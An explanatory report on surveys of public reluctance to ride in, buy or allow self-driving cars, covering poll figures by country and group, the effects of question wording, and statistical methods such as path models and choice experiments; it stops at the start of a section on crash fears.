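# Why people are reluctant to use self-driving cars: what surveys show about safety, liability, privacy and congestion

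## Self-driving cars and how many people say they would ride in one

A self-driving car drives itself without a person supervising it, at least in some places or conditions. A few companies now run such cars as taxis in American cities, where people order them by app and ride with nobody at the wheel. Most people in the United States and Britain have never been inside one. Only a minority tell pollsters they would feel comfortable riding in one, and even fewer say they would want to own one. People worry about crashes, who pays after a crash, what the cameras record, and how the cars might affect traffic.

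### Levels of automation, robotaxis and private cars

SAE, an engineering body that writes standards for vehicles, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person has to keep watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and the person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to take over, as long as the car stays within the area and conditions its maker designed it for. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

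Much of drivers' first-hand experience is with Level 2 systems, which are only partly automated. Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Ford sell partly automated systems, and Gizmodo noted in spring 2026 that these generally still need a person to oversee them. Someone who has one of these systems in mind when answering a question about "self-driving" is judging a different technology from a car that drives without supervision.

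A robotaxi is a self-driving car that people hire by the trip. The operating company maintains the car and decides where it may go, and the passenger commits to a single journey. Buying a self-driving car would be a much bigger commitment, and for most people it is still hypothetical. Kelley Blue Book, an American car-buying guide, wrote in 2025 that no true self-driving car was on sale in the United States.

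Robotaxis operate in only some places. By spring 2026, according to Gizmodo, Google's sister company Waymo was carrying passengers in 11 American cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and planned to add more. Uber had announced its own fleet with the carmakers Rivian and Lucid. In Britain, which started later, the Labour government aimed as of October 2025 to get self-driving cars onto the roads within two years, according to *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* (Visavadia, 2025).

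The expected benefits of self-driving cars depend on people using them. A self-driving car that crashes less often than a human driver prevents crashes only on trips a person would otherwise have driven. The more optimistic emissions forecasts also depend on many people switching.

Researchers usually call willingness to use self-driving cars "acceptance", but the word covers three different things: riding in a self-driving car, buying one, and allowing them on the road. A person may accept one of these without accepting the others. A commuter might take a robotaxi home but never want to own one. Someone who would never ride in one may still see no reason to ban them, and a taxi driver may think they are safe but want them banned anyway.

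### Riding

The most solid recent figure on riding comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling institute. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, so this is a probability sample, and the answers should match those of the whole adult population within a known margin. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reported that 7% would be extremely or very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 71% not too or not at all comfortable. The last group includes the 43% of all adults who chose "not at all".

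*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, analyses a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026. Its questionnaire differed from Pew's, using a five-point scale and the term "autonomous vehicle", but the results were similar: 24.7% would feel somewhat or very comfortable riding alone, compared with 23% who would feel at least somewhat comfortable in Pew's survey. Only 16.1% would feel comfortable sharing the ride with strangers, so part of the unease about shared robotaxis concerns the other passengers.

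More people say they want to ride in a driverless car than say they would be comfortable in one. *Driverless Cars* (2026), by the polling company YouGov, asked 1,112 US adult citizens in May 2026 whether they would "personally want to ride in a driverless car" if they had the opportunity. It found that 32% definitely or probably would, 55% definitely or probably would not, and 4% already had. YouGov draws respondents from a panel of people who volunteered to take surveys, then weights them to match the population by age, sex, education, past vote and other characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for other ways volunteers differ from the population, such as being more at ease with technology, so the gap between YouGov's 32% and Pew's 23% may come partly from the sample. It may also reflect a real difference between wanting a ride and feeling comfortable during it, since many people would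 like to try something once even if they don't expect to enjoy it.

In the YouGov poll, 19% chose "probably would", 22% "probably would not" and 10% "not sure", so about half the sample gave no firm answer. Another 33% firmly refused.

*Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025) reports on a January 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, of 888 drivers from a probability panel. Only 13% would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and six in ten were afraid to. Most (74%) had heard of robotaxis, and 53% would not choose to ride in one. My Central Oregon's *AAA*, a local news item on the same survey, gives the share who would: 27% of Millennials, 23% of Generation X and 13% of Baby Boomers. Together with the 53% who would not, these figures suggest that about a quarter of drivers were undecided.

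### Buying

Far fewer people want to own a self-driving car. James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* that in an October 2025 Gallup poll, 19% of Americans said they would own or lease one if the technology became widely available in the next 20 years, while 73% said they would rather own a car they drive themselves. When Gallup asked the same question in 2018, the figures were 19% and 75%.

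Over those seven years, the share of Americans who expect self-driving cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share who want one did not rise.

Gallup's question compares a self-driving car with one the respondent drives, so some people may refuse the self-driving car simply because they like driving. *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles* (Tennant, Stares and Howard, 2019) provides some evidence that this matters. It surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries and found that those who enjoyed driving more viewed self-driving cars less favorably. Answers to questions about buying a self-driving car therefore reflect enjoyment of driving as well as any fear of the technology.

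Visavadia cited a survey that found similar reluctance in Britain, where 84% of respondents would not buy a self-driving car and 66% had a negative opinion of such cars. At least 18% of respondents therefore would not buy one even though they did not report a negative opinion.

### Allowing them on the road

In the May 2026 poll, YouGov also asked Americans whether they would "support or oppose allowing driverless taxis to operate in your city or town". Overall, 31% said they would support it, 51% said they would oppose it, and 18% were unsure. These totals are close to those for riding, though people did not necessarily answer both questions the same way. Among men, 47% had ridden in a self-driving car or wanted to, but only 38% would support driverless taxis locally.

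Opposition looks firmer in Britain. On 29 January 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults in Great Britain whether the country should allow fully driverless cars on its roads, explaining that such cars have no human driver. Twenty per cent said yes, 62% said no, and 18% did not know. This question was blunter than the American one because it covered every road in the country and every kind of self-driving car, and asked only whether to allow them. An American who "somewhat opposes" robotaxis in town might well not support a national ban.

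One day later, another pollster, The Harris Poll UK, asked 1,000 UK adults about taxis and published the results under a much more positive headline, *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them*. The first poll was about what the law should permit, and the second was about what consumers would use. Someone can object to driverless taxis being legal and still take one because it is cheap, so the difference does not mean that opinion changed overnight.

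Whether to allow the cars is also the only one of the three questions that affects everybody, because people who never order a robotaxi will still cross the street in front of one. Tennant and colleagues pointed out that most people would first encounter a self-driving car while sharing the road with it, yet few of the surveys they reviewed had asked about this. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 22.0% of respondents would feel comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car and 24.5% driving alongside one, which made them about as uneasy outside the car as in it. Three in four respondents thought that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation.

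### The trend since 2019

AAA has run its survey every year since 2016, and the results have varied. Automotive Fleet reported that the share of drivers who were afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. By January 2025 it had fallen to about 60%. The share who trusted the cars fell from 15% in 2022 to 9% in 2024, then rose to 13% in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book and Puma. The latest survey had fewer than 900 respondents, so the rise from 9% to 13% is about as large as chance alone might produce and is weak evidence of a recovery.

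The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a separate body that does research for AAA, provides a better guide to long-run trends. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on the Foundation's probability survey, which has included the same questions each summer since 2019. The researchers kept one response per household, weighted the data, and tested each trend with logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a given answer change from year to year. Comfort with fully automated robotaxis and privately owned Level 5 cars fell over the period, while comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose.

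That contrast makes it hard to put the whole decline down to a general dislike of machines in charge. YouGov found a similar contrast in London. *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reported in November 2026 that most Londoners were uncomfortable with self-driving cars, but *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* reported that most would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board. Trains run on their own tracks, away from cyclists. Londoners are also used to driverless trains, because the Docklands Light Railway has run without a driver in a cab since 1987.

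The AAA Foundation found that American drivers increasingly preferred Level 2 systems in their own cars, thought them safer and trusted them more. They seem to want more help with driving while staying in control of the car.

The AAA Foundation's analysis covers only licensed drivers aged 16 and over who reported at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. That group has presumably grown since 2019. If the newcomers are warier than the enthusiasts who knew about the technology early, average comfort could fall even if nobody changed their mind.

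On 1 October 2026, Broderick (2026) reported on an American news network, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that the public may be warming to self-driving cars. This report and the earlier decline can both be right, because the AAA Foundation's data stop in the summer of 2025, more than a year before the report. The data also concern comfort with a Level 5 car, one that could go anywhere, which no robotaxi company offers.

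In YouGov's polls, more Americans were willing to try a self-driving car in late 2024 than in September 2023, and more would allow robotaxis in their city. There is little sign that this growth continued up to the spring of 2026. In late 2024, 37% said they would ride in a self-driving car and 52% said they would not. By May 2026 the figures were 32% and 55%, though each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the apparent decline could be noise. Support for local robotaxis hardly changed over the same period, from 32% to 31%.

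Openness may instead be growing in particular places. Kothari, in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, reported in January 2026 that people in cities where Waymo operates were more likely to accept self-driving cars, while most people elsewhere remained sceptical. Waymo chose those cities, though, and their residents may have been keener to begin with. In YouGov's brand tracking, the public's general impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while the share who would consider using it grew (*Tracking Waymo's appeal*, 2026). Both could happen if people within reach of the service were becoming more interested in using it while people who knew it only from the news were liking it less. For the years up to 2025, the decline found by the AAA Foundation deserves more weight than any headline about warming attitudes, because it is based on random samples and unchanged questions. The national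 trend since the summer of 2026 is less certain.

### Differences by sex, age and country

Opinion varies more by sex and age than by almost anything else the pollsters record. The table gives YouGov's American figures from May 2026, excluding people who were unsure and the few who had already ridden in a self-driving car.

| Group | Would ride | Would not ride | Support local robotaxis | Oppose local robotaxis |
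|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42% | 41% | 38% | 43% |
| Women | 22% | 67% | 25% | 59% |
| Aged 18–29 | 42% | 38% | 39% | 38% |
| Aged 30–44 | 35% | 43% | 39% | 43% |
| Aged 45–64 | 30% | 59% | 29% | 56% |
| Aged 65 and over | 18% | 76% | 18% | 65% |

Men are evenly split on whether they would ride in a self-driving car, while women say they would not by three to one. The subgroups are small, so the differences between neighbouring age groups may not be real. The group aged 65 and over, for example, has 217 people and a margin of error of roughly nine points. The gaps between the youngest and oldest groups and between men and women are far too wide to be due to sampling error.

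Richer Americans were also more willing to ride, at 39% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more and 29% of those below $50,000. So were 40% of people in the West, where most of the early robotaxi services started, compared with 26% in the Northeast. The gap between parties was small for an American poll, with 37% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats willing to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, comfort rose with education, and people with a graduate degree were about three times as likely to feel comfortable as those who had gone no further than high school. The strongest predictor was having ridden in a self-driving car before, though people who choose to ride are not a random sample.

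Gallup similarly found that men, graduates, higher earners, suburban residents and people of colour were more willing to buy a self-driving car. Large majorities in each of these groups would still rather drive themselves.

The widest source for comparing countries is the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes ask the same questions in their own countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries to the question "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the paper counted 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. On average, 57% of respondents were uncomfortable. Discomfort was above average in the United States, below average in Japan and South Korea, and highest in the Philippines. Fieldwork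 ran from late 2022 to early 2026, a long time for this technology, so some of the differences between countries may be due to when each was surveyed.

Bautista and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in attitudes lies between countries and how much between people within the same country. Across the three uses of AI in their report, countries accounted for only about 5 to 7%. That sounds as if nationality hardly matters, which would be a misreading. The measure is the intraclass correlation, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is usually calculated as

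σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where σ² is the variance between countries on the log-odds scale and π²/3 stands for the spread among individuals. A value of 5 to 7% puts σ between about 0.42 and 0.50. Starting from an average of 57%, a country one standard deviation above would have some 67 to 69% of its people uncomfortable, and a country one standard deviation below about 45 to 47%. So countries can differ by 20 points or more even though knowing someone's nationality is a poor way to guess that person's answer.

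Britain is not among the 29, but it was the most wary of the countries in YouGov's November 2026 comparison, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% of Britons uneasy about driverless cars. Pew's figure for Americans is similar, at 71%, but the two pollsters used different questions and samples, so the similarity should not count for much.

### How wording moves the figures

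Tennant and colleagues reviewed 58 surveys from 2014 to January 2018 and found that the terms varied. Some researchers asked about "vehicles" and others about "cars", which they described as autonomous, automated, driverless or self-driving. Most academic researchers explained the technology before asking about it, which risks steering the answers. One team, for example, showed respondents a Google video that promoted Google's own car. Commercial pollsters often explained less. Of 17 commercial surveys with enough published detail to judge, 13 found more negative than positive views, and so did the European Commission's Eurobarometer, which sends interviewers to randomly chosen homes. The generally negative result therefore does not depend on one pollster's wording, although wording does affect how negative the result is.

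People are more comfortable with self-driving vehicles when survey questions allow for limited uses or conditions. In a 2019 AAA survey of 1,008 Americans, 53% were comfortable with more limited uses of fully self-driving vehicles (Insurance Journal, 2019). In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,002 US adults about driverless taxis and let their answers depend on the weather. Only 11% would be comfortable riding in one whatever the conditions, another 29% would be comfortable in good weather, and 53% would not be comfortable under any circumstances. In total, 40% would be comfortable in at least some conditions, well above the 23% in Pew's survey.

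YouGov then asked the same people to choose between a taxi with a human driver and one with no driver, with cost and convenience equal. 78% chose the human driver and 9% the driverless taxi. When YouGov asked a similar question in Britain that October, 85% chose the human driver and 6% the driverless taxi, although 34% of Britons had been comfortable with a driverless taxi in at least some weather. Many people who would accept a robotaxi do not prefer one, so polls find much less support when people are asked which they prefer than when they are asked what they would tolerate. In practice, price and waiting time are seldom equal, so the preference question on its own may understate how many people would ride.

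The share who refuse outright also depends on which answers a survey offers. AAA found 53% of drivers unwilling to choose a robotaxi in January 2025. Molla (2025), in *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving*, cited a survey from that summer by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, in which about 70% of Americans would not ride in one. Refusal is unlikely to have risen 17 points in a few months. A quarter of AAA's respondents were uncommitted, and if the second survey gave people less room to be undecided, most such people would probably have answered "no".

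Some of the confusion comes from how surveys are reported. Auto Express' *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* covered a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 people in six European countries, and added that 63% of people in Spain and 34% in the UK would travel in an autonomous car. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, because Spain and the UK alone would raise the six-country average above 13% unless their samples were unusually small. Autonomous Vehicle International, apparently writing about the same survey, gave 63% and 34% as the shares who trust AI in cars. That is almost certainly correct, since AI in cars includes lane-keeping and adaptive cruise control, which 53% of the drivers surveyed were comfortable with.

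Surveys disagree even on how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Gallup found 10% in October 2025, Pew 5% in February 2026, Batur and Pendyala 7% at about the same time, and YouGov 4% in May. The share who have ever ridden in one cannot have halved over one winter, so some of Gallup's respondents may have been thinking of an airport shuttle, or of a friend's Tesla with the driver-assistance system switched on.

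## How surveys measure what puts people off

Polls that count how many people would refuse to use a self-driving car don't show why. Researchers mostly use four methods to find the reasons. They ask people to tick worries on a list, or have them rate each worry and then estimate how the ratings relate to one another. They also ask people to choose between described cars at different prices, or give people different information and compare their answers. The same worry can appear decisive with one method and trivial with another, even within a single study.

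### Lists of concerns

The simplest method is to list possible problems and ask respondents which ones worry them. This shows how common a worry is once the survey has mentioned it, but shows little about how much it matters. A respondent can tick crashes, hacking and traffic jams without indicating whether any of these would stop them from using a self-driving car.

Answers also depend on whether a survey asks people to choose from a list of concerns or a list of benefits. *The roles of perceived personal safety and perceived vehicle safety*, by Yin, Cherchi and colleagues, collects earlier findings on safety. In a survey of university students, 82% ranked safety as their most important concern about self-driving cars. In two other surveys, 75% of respondents regarded safety as the most attractive feature of automated driving and 84% rated it the most important benefit. These seemingly contradictory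 results are compatible, because someone who cares about safety above all may well pick it from either list.

A worry that many people tick in a survey may still change few decisions. Suppose 80% of the people who would ride in a self-driving car tick hacking, and so do 80% of those who would not. Hacking might then top the list of worries, but knowing whether somebody ticked it would not help predict whether they would ride. Some may think the alternative is no better, since their phones already record where they go. Others may have another decisive reason, such as a love of driving, and would refuse to ride even if nobody could hack the car.

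*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a 2024 Pew survey in which 78% of Americans called drivers distracted by cellphones a major problem in their area. Among people with the same general attitude to AI, those who worried about the human drivers around them thought slightly better of AI as a driver. But the worried were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The study measured how well people thought AI drives compared with humans, not whether they would ride in a self-driving car.

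### Rating scales and path models

Academic studies usually ask people to rate statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree", instead of ticking a box. Researchers average or otherwise combine the ratings for several statements to score one underlying belief, called a construct. They then use a path model to estimate how the constructs relate to one another and to people's intention to use a self-driving car.

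Most of these models derive from the Technology Acceptance Model, which Fred Davis and colleagues developed in the 1980s to explain why people use computer systems. In that model, a person's beliefs about a system shape their attitude to it, their attitude shapes their intention to use it, and their intention leads to use. In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues combined it with several rival models to form the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which they extended to consumer products in 2012 as UTAUT2. The table gives the constructs as they apply to self-driving cars.

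| Construct | Model | What it means for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Technology Acceptance Model | Belief that the car would improve one's travel |
| Perceived ease of use | Technology Acceptance Model | Belief that using the car would take little effort |
| Attitude | Technology Acceptance Model | Overall liking or dislike of the idea of using it |
| Performance expectancy | UTAUT | Expected gains from using it, much like perceived usefulness |
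| Effort expectancy | UTAUT | Expected ease of using it, much like perceived ease of use |
| Social influence | UTAUT | Belief that people who matter to the respondent favour using it |
| Facilitating conditions | UTAUT | Belief that the necessary help, equipment and infrastructure exist |
| Hedonic motivation | UTAUT2 | Expected enjoyment |
| Price value | UTAUT2 | Belief that the benefits are worth the cost |
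| Habit | UTAUT2 | Tendency to use it automatically because of past use |
| Intention to use | All three | Statement that one would use it |

None of these constructs covers the fear of being hurt, which hardly arises with office software, so researchers on self-driving cars add trust and several kinds of perceived risk. *The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public’s acceptance*, for example, added trust, safety risk and privacy risk to the Technology Acceptance Model and tested the extended model on 216 survey responses. Trust was the strongest predictor of a favourable attitude, and attitude and usefulness together predicted intention to use. *Decoding urban adoption of AI‑driven cabs* (2026), which studied driverless taxis in China, extended UTAUT2 with confidence in institutions and the ethical rules behind the car's decisions.

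Not all of the original constructs apply well to self-driving vehicles, either. Rafe and Das's review of earlier work found that usefulness predicted intention better than ease of use did. In a Greek study of automated public transport, expected enjoyment was the strongest predictor and expected effort had no significant effect, perhaps because the passenger has nothing to do.

A path model is a set of regressions that share variables. A simple one might be

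trust = a × usefulness + b × safety risk + error

intention = c × trust + d × usefulness + error

The letters a to d are path coefficients. Each gives the estimated change in the score on the left, in standard deviations, when one score on the right rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Safety risk isn't in the second line, but it can still affect intention through trust, and this indirect effect equals b × c. If b were −0.4 and c were 0.5, a person one standard deviation more worried about safety would score 0.2 standard deviations lower on intention.

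Researchers choose which belief leads to which in their models, and the data seldom show whether they chose correctly. Yin and colleagues assumed that feeling safe leads to trust. When they tested the reverse, one of their two safety measures stopped being significant, which they took as support for their original order. They also cite a field experiment that supported the reverse order. Because respondents normally rate everything in one sitting, the survey cannot show which belief came first. People may call self-driving cars unsafe because they already dislike them.

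### When one worry absorbs another

A worry that seems to matter by itself can have no apparent effect once a second worry is added to a regression, because the regression holds the other scores fixed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example in *The impact of privacy risk perception on initial trust in autonomous vehicle*. They surveyed 524 people in China who held driving licences and did not work in the self-driving industry, along with 165 people who worked in it. The survey covered Level 3 cars, in which a person must take over when prompted. It measured initial trust, meaning trust before any direct experience, rather than willingness to ride in, buy or allow the cars.

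Among the 524 non-professionals, trust had a correlation of −0.69 with perceived safety risk and −0.49 with perceived privacy risk. People who worried about one risk also tended to worry about the other (a correlation of 0.71), so the −0.49 may overstate how strongly privacy concerns alone are related to trust.

When a regression has just two predictors, their standardised weights follow from the three correlations. Write T for trust, S for safety risk and P for privacy risk, and r for the correlation between any two of them. Then

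safety weight = (r_TS − r_TP × r_SP) / (1 − r_SP²)

= (−0.69 + 0.49 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.71²)

= (−0.69 + 0.348) / 0.496 = −0.69

privacy weight = (r_TP − r_TS × r_SP) / (1 − r_SP²)

= (−0.49 + 0.69 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.71²)

= (−0.49 + 0.490) / 0.496 = 0.00

When safety worry and privacy worry are used together to predict trust, the weight on safety is unchanged and the weight on privacy falls to zero. People one standard deviation above average in privacy worry are, on average, 0.71 standard deviations above average in safety worry. That much extra safety worry goes with 0.71 × 0.69 = 0.49 standard deviations less trust, which accounts for the entire correlation between privacy worry and trust. With 524 people, the margin of error on the privacy weight is about ±0.09, so privacy worry could still have a small effect.

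These weights also depend on which other scores are in the model, so a path coefficient for safety means little without a list of them. Sun and colleagues' own regression also included usefulness, perceived defects and social influence. Safety's weight then shrank to −0.22, while social influence had a weight of 0.51. Privacy's weight was −0.10 for the non-professionals, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

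A weight of zero for privacy means only that, among people equally worried about safety, those more worried about privacy trust the car no less. Privacy concerns can still reduce trust by making people more worried about safety. For example, a data leak might convince someone that the manufacturer is careless and that its cars must therefore be unsafe. The privacy weight leaves out this effect because it is calculated with safety concerns held fixed.

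### Choice experiments

Choice experiments make people give something up, whereas ratings let them object to everything at once. Each respondent chooses between two or more options with different features and prices, then repeats the task with other combinations. The researcher uses these choices to work out how much weight people put on each feature.

The usual model assigns each option a utility, V, which is a weighted sum of its features and its price:

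V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_price × price

Here each x is the amount of a feature and each β is its weight. The price weight is normally negative. People don't always choose the option with the higher V, because they also care about things the researcher has not measured. The logit model allows for this by giving the probability of choosing option A over option B as

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B))

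If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A pulls ahead. Willingness to pay for a feature is the price increase that would leave V where it was:

willingness to pay = −β_feature / β_price

Daziano, Sarrias and Leard (2017), in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay to Let Cars Drive for Them?*, concluded that many people would pay a significant amount for automation when buying a car. Yin and colleagues applied the same kind of model to single taxi rides. They recruited 509 people in Newcastle in 2022 and 544 in Toronto in 2023. Each person made eight choices between an ordinary taxi and an automated taxi with no driver. The options varied in fare, travel time, waiting time, customer ratings and the number of customers that day, and the automated taxi could be electric or petrol.

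In Newcastle the weight was −0.446 for the fare, −0.108 for waiting time and 0.434 for a good customer review. Taking fares in pounds and time in minutes, the willingness to pay for an extra minute of waiting is

−(−0.108) / (−0.446) = −0.24

The minus sign means that people would need about 24 pence in compensation to wait a minute longer, or would pay that much to wait a minute less. A good review was worth about 97 pence (0.434 / 0.446).

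Yin and colleagues also had respondents rate statements about trust and safety and included the ratings in the choice model. The result, called a hybrid choice model, measures the effects of trust and fare on the same scale. One extra point of trust on the five-point scale added 2.19 to the utility of the automated taxi, as much as a fare cut of £4.90. Apart from trust, the model included a constant of −7.97 that lowered the automated taxi's utility. For a woman of 30 or over choosing between a petrol automated taxi and an ordinary one with the same fare, time and reviews, a trust score of 3 gives a utility difference of −7.97 + 3 × 2.19 = −1.40. The probability that she picks the automated taxi is then about 20%. A score of 4 raises the difference to 0.79 and the probability to 69%. With a score of 3, she would need a discount of about £3.10 to be equally likely to choose either taxi. These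 figures are for someone typical in every respect that the model leaves unexplained.

The £4.90 figure comes from comparing the choices of people with different levels of trust. The experiment didn't change anyone's trust, so a company that raised it by one point might gain less than £4.90.

The logit formula gives another reason why a common worry may change few decisions. Suppose relieving a worry adds 0.5 to the utility of a self-driving car. For a person who is undecided, with a utility of 0, the chance of choosing the car rises from 50% to 62%. For someone whose utility starts at −4, it rises from 1.8% to 2.9%. If most people who report the worry are firmly against the cars anyway, relieving it will persuade very few of them.

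Some newer experiments build people's worries into the options they choose between. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* had 1,032 Koreans choose between cars that differed in price, annual accident probability, who was responsible for an accident, and whether the car protected its driver or a pedestrian. *Reliability, Resilience, and Alerts* (2025) used a choice survey to ask 403 Americans about system reliability, how well the sensors handle problems, and what the car does when something fails. *Consumer Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Data Privacy in Automated Vehicles* (Huang and Qian, 2025) found that people's choices depended significantly on who owned the car's data, where it was stored and how much extra privacy protection cost. So privacy can affect choices when the description mentions it explicitly, even though it had no separate weight in the regression on trust.

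Choice experiments present each feature of a car as a fact. A respondent who reads that a car has a certain yearly chance of an accident will probably accept the number for the exercise, but a customer might not believe it. The experiments show how people would trade safety against money if they believed the safety figures, but much of the reluctance may come from people who don't believe them.

### Changing what people are told

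To find out whether information changes people's minds, researchers can give it to some respondents, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers is good evidence that the information caused it.

In *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) asked 1,902 Norwegians to read about a small self-driving bus that passengers would order by app and might share. The description varied at random in whether a steward was on board, whether the seats faced forwards or towards the other passengers, and whether the passengers in the picture were ethnically mixed. The study scored acceptance of the service from 1 to 5, using 14 statements.

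None of the variations made a significant difference. The average score was 3.28 without a steward and 3.27 with one. It was 3.26 when seats faced other passengers and 3.29 when they faced forward. Each comparison had about 950 people per group, so a true difference of much more than a tenth of a point is unlikely.

The result for the steward is surprising, since the absence of any human in charge is supposed to frighten people. Aasvik and colleagues suggest that the descriptions may have been too weak, and that respondents may have assumed somebody was supervising the bus remotely. Averaging the 14 ratings could also have hidden an effect. If removing the steward lowered two of them by 0.3 points without changing the others, the average would fall by only 0.04, too little for the study to detect. A sentence and a picture did not shift people's overall view, but they might still feel differently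 on boarding an empty bus.

Stronger information can greatly affect trust. Sun and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment on privacy, whose wording appears in their 2025 preprint. Participants read about one company that encrypted its data transfers and masked personal details, and another from which hackers had stolen drivers' names, phone numbers and journeys. Among 93 non-professionals, trust averaged 4.31 out of 5 for the first company's cars and 1.99 for the second's. Among 90 professionals, the averages were much closer, at 3.07 and 2.87.

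In a further experiment with 155 non-professionals, trust was 4.33 before they read about either company. Afterwards, it was 4.40 for the careful company and 1.90 for the one with the leak. Reassurance barely raised trust, though trust was already so high that it had little room to rise.

These are the same kind of people for whom privacy had a weight of about zero in the regression. The survey compared people's existing worries, and the non-professionals' average privacy worry was fairly low, at 2.44 out of 5. The experiment gave them a reason to worry. A survey can therefore show that a worry explains little today without showing how a scandal would change that.

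The drop of more than two points probably overstates the effect of privacy alone. Every participant read about both companies, so they could easily notice the contrast and guess what the researchers were looking for. A company that loses its customers' data also looks incompetent, so people may have doubted its driving software.

### Many worries or one general dislike

The attitudes measured in these studies tend to correlate strongly. People who find self-driving cars useful also tend to trust them, expect to enjoy them and think their friends would approve. Joost de Winter and Sina Nordhoff, who study automated driving, therefore proposed in earlier work that a single general acceptance factor may explain most of the answers. On this view, a long questionnaire about safety, usefulness and enjoyment largely measures the same general like or dislike of self-driving cars repeatedly.

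Aasvik and colleagues combined answers to 14 statements into a single factor and used it as their outcome. The statements centred on trust and usefulness, but also covered safety, social norms, enjoyment and climate. People answered them consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. The combined score also rose steadily with intention to use the service. Aasvik and colleagues cite earlier tests in which one factor was the best statistical summary of the many UTAUT-type constructs, though they note that other studies disagree.

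If the idea is right, it undermines much of the ranking of worries by path coefficient. Answers about safety and privacy would both partly reflect the same dislike, and the larger coefficient would go to whichever set of statements measured that dislike more accurately. The coefficient of zero for privacy in the worked example might then show only that the safety statements measured it better.

A high alpha is weak evidence for a single factor, however, because alpha rises with the number of statements. With 14 statements, an alpha of 0.92 requires an average correlation of only about 0.45. Two groups of seven statements, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.32 across the groups, would produce the same alpha. The analysis behind the Norwegian score had also dropped some statements that fitted a single factor poorly, so the remaining statements were bound to correlate more strongly.

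Sun and colleagues' figures give another reason for doubt. The correlation between perceived usefulness and privacy risk was −0.34 among non-professionals but −0.10, which was not significant, among professionals. The correlation between safety and privacy risk was also weaker among professionals, at 0.51 instead of 0.71. People who work on the technology seem able to think a car is useful but bad for privacy. The general factor may partly reflect how little most respondents know about self-driving cars, and it could separate into distinct attitudes as they learn more. For now, small differences between worries in a path model of the general public deserve little weight. There is better evidence that a worry matters separately when it changes choices or trust in an experiment.

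### Who answers, and what they are answering about

Most of these studies rely on people who signed up to take surveys, and these people can be far from typical. Sun and colleagues recruited their non-professionals through an online platform and dropped those with no education beyond school from the analysis because there were so few. The remaining non-professionals gave the cars an average trust score of 4.04 out of 5, although the preprint cites an industry survey in which 60 to 70% of respondents lacked trust in self-driving cars. In Yin and colleagues' Newcastle sample, 13.6% were under 30, compared with 35% of the city's population. Aasvik and colleagues first invited people by text message, which only 3% answered, and then turned to people who had taken an earlier transport survey. Their final sample was 63% male, and only 5% were under 30.

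A sample with the wrong mix of people can misestimate how strongly beliefs are related, as well as their average levels. Researchers often defend such samples by saying that they want to know how beliefs relate to one another, which doesn't require a perfect cross-section of the public, but this holds only if the relationships are the same in everyone. In Sun and colleagues' survey, worry about privacy went with significantly lower trust among professionals but had no clear effect among other respondents. Path models fitted to probability samples, such as Rafe and Das's, avoid much of this problem, but they are limited to the questions the pollster asked.

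Nearly all the answers are also hypothetical. Respondents predict how they would use a product most of them have never tried, and they face no consequences if they are wrong, so stated intentions can differ from actual riding. Surveying people in a city with robotaxis only partly solves this. For *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2025) surveyed people in Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs a large robotaxi service. Respondents may have had first-hand experience of the service, but the study measured adoption by how often they chose the robotaxi in ten hypothetical scenarios.

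## Fear of crashes and the crash record

Most Americans think self-driving cars are more dangerous than cars driven by people. The best crash data suggest the opposite, but they cover only one company, Waymo, in the cities where it operates. How much this belief conflicts with the data depends on which dangers people have in mind and what the data can measure.

### What people are afraid of

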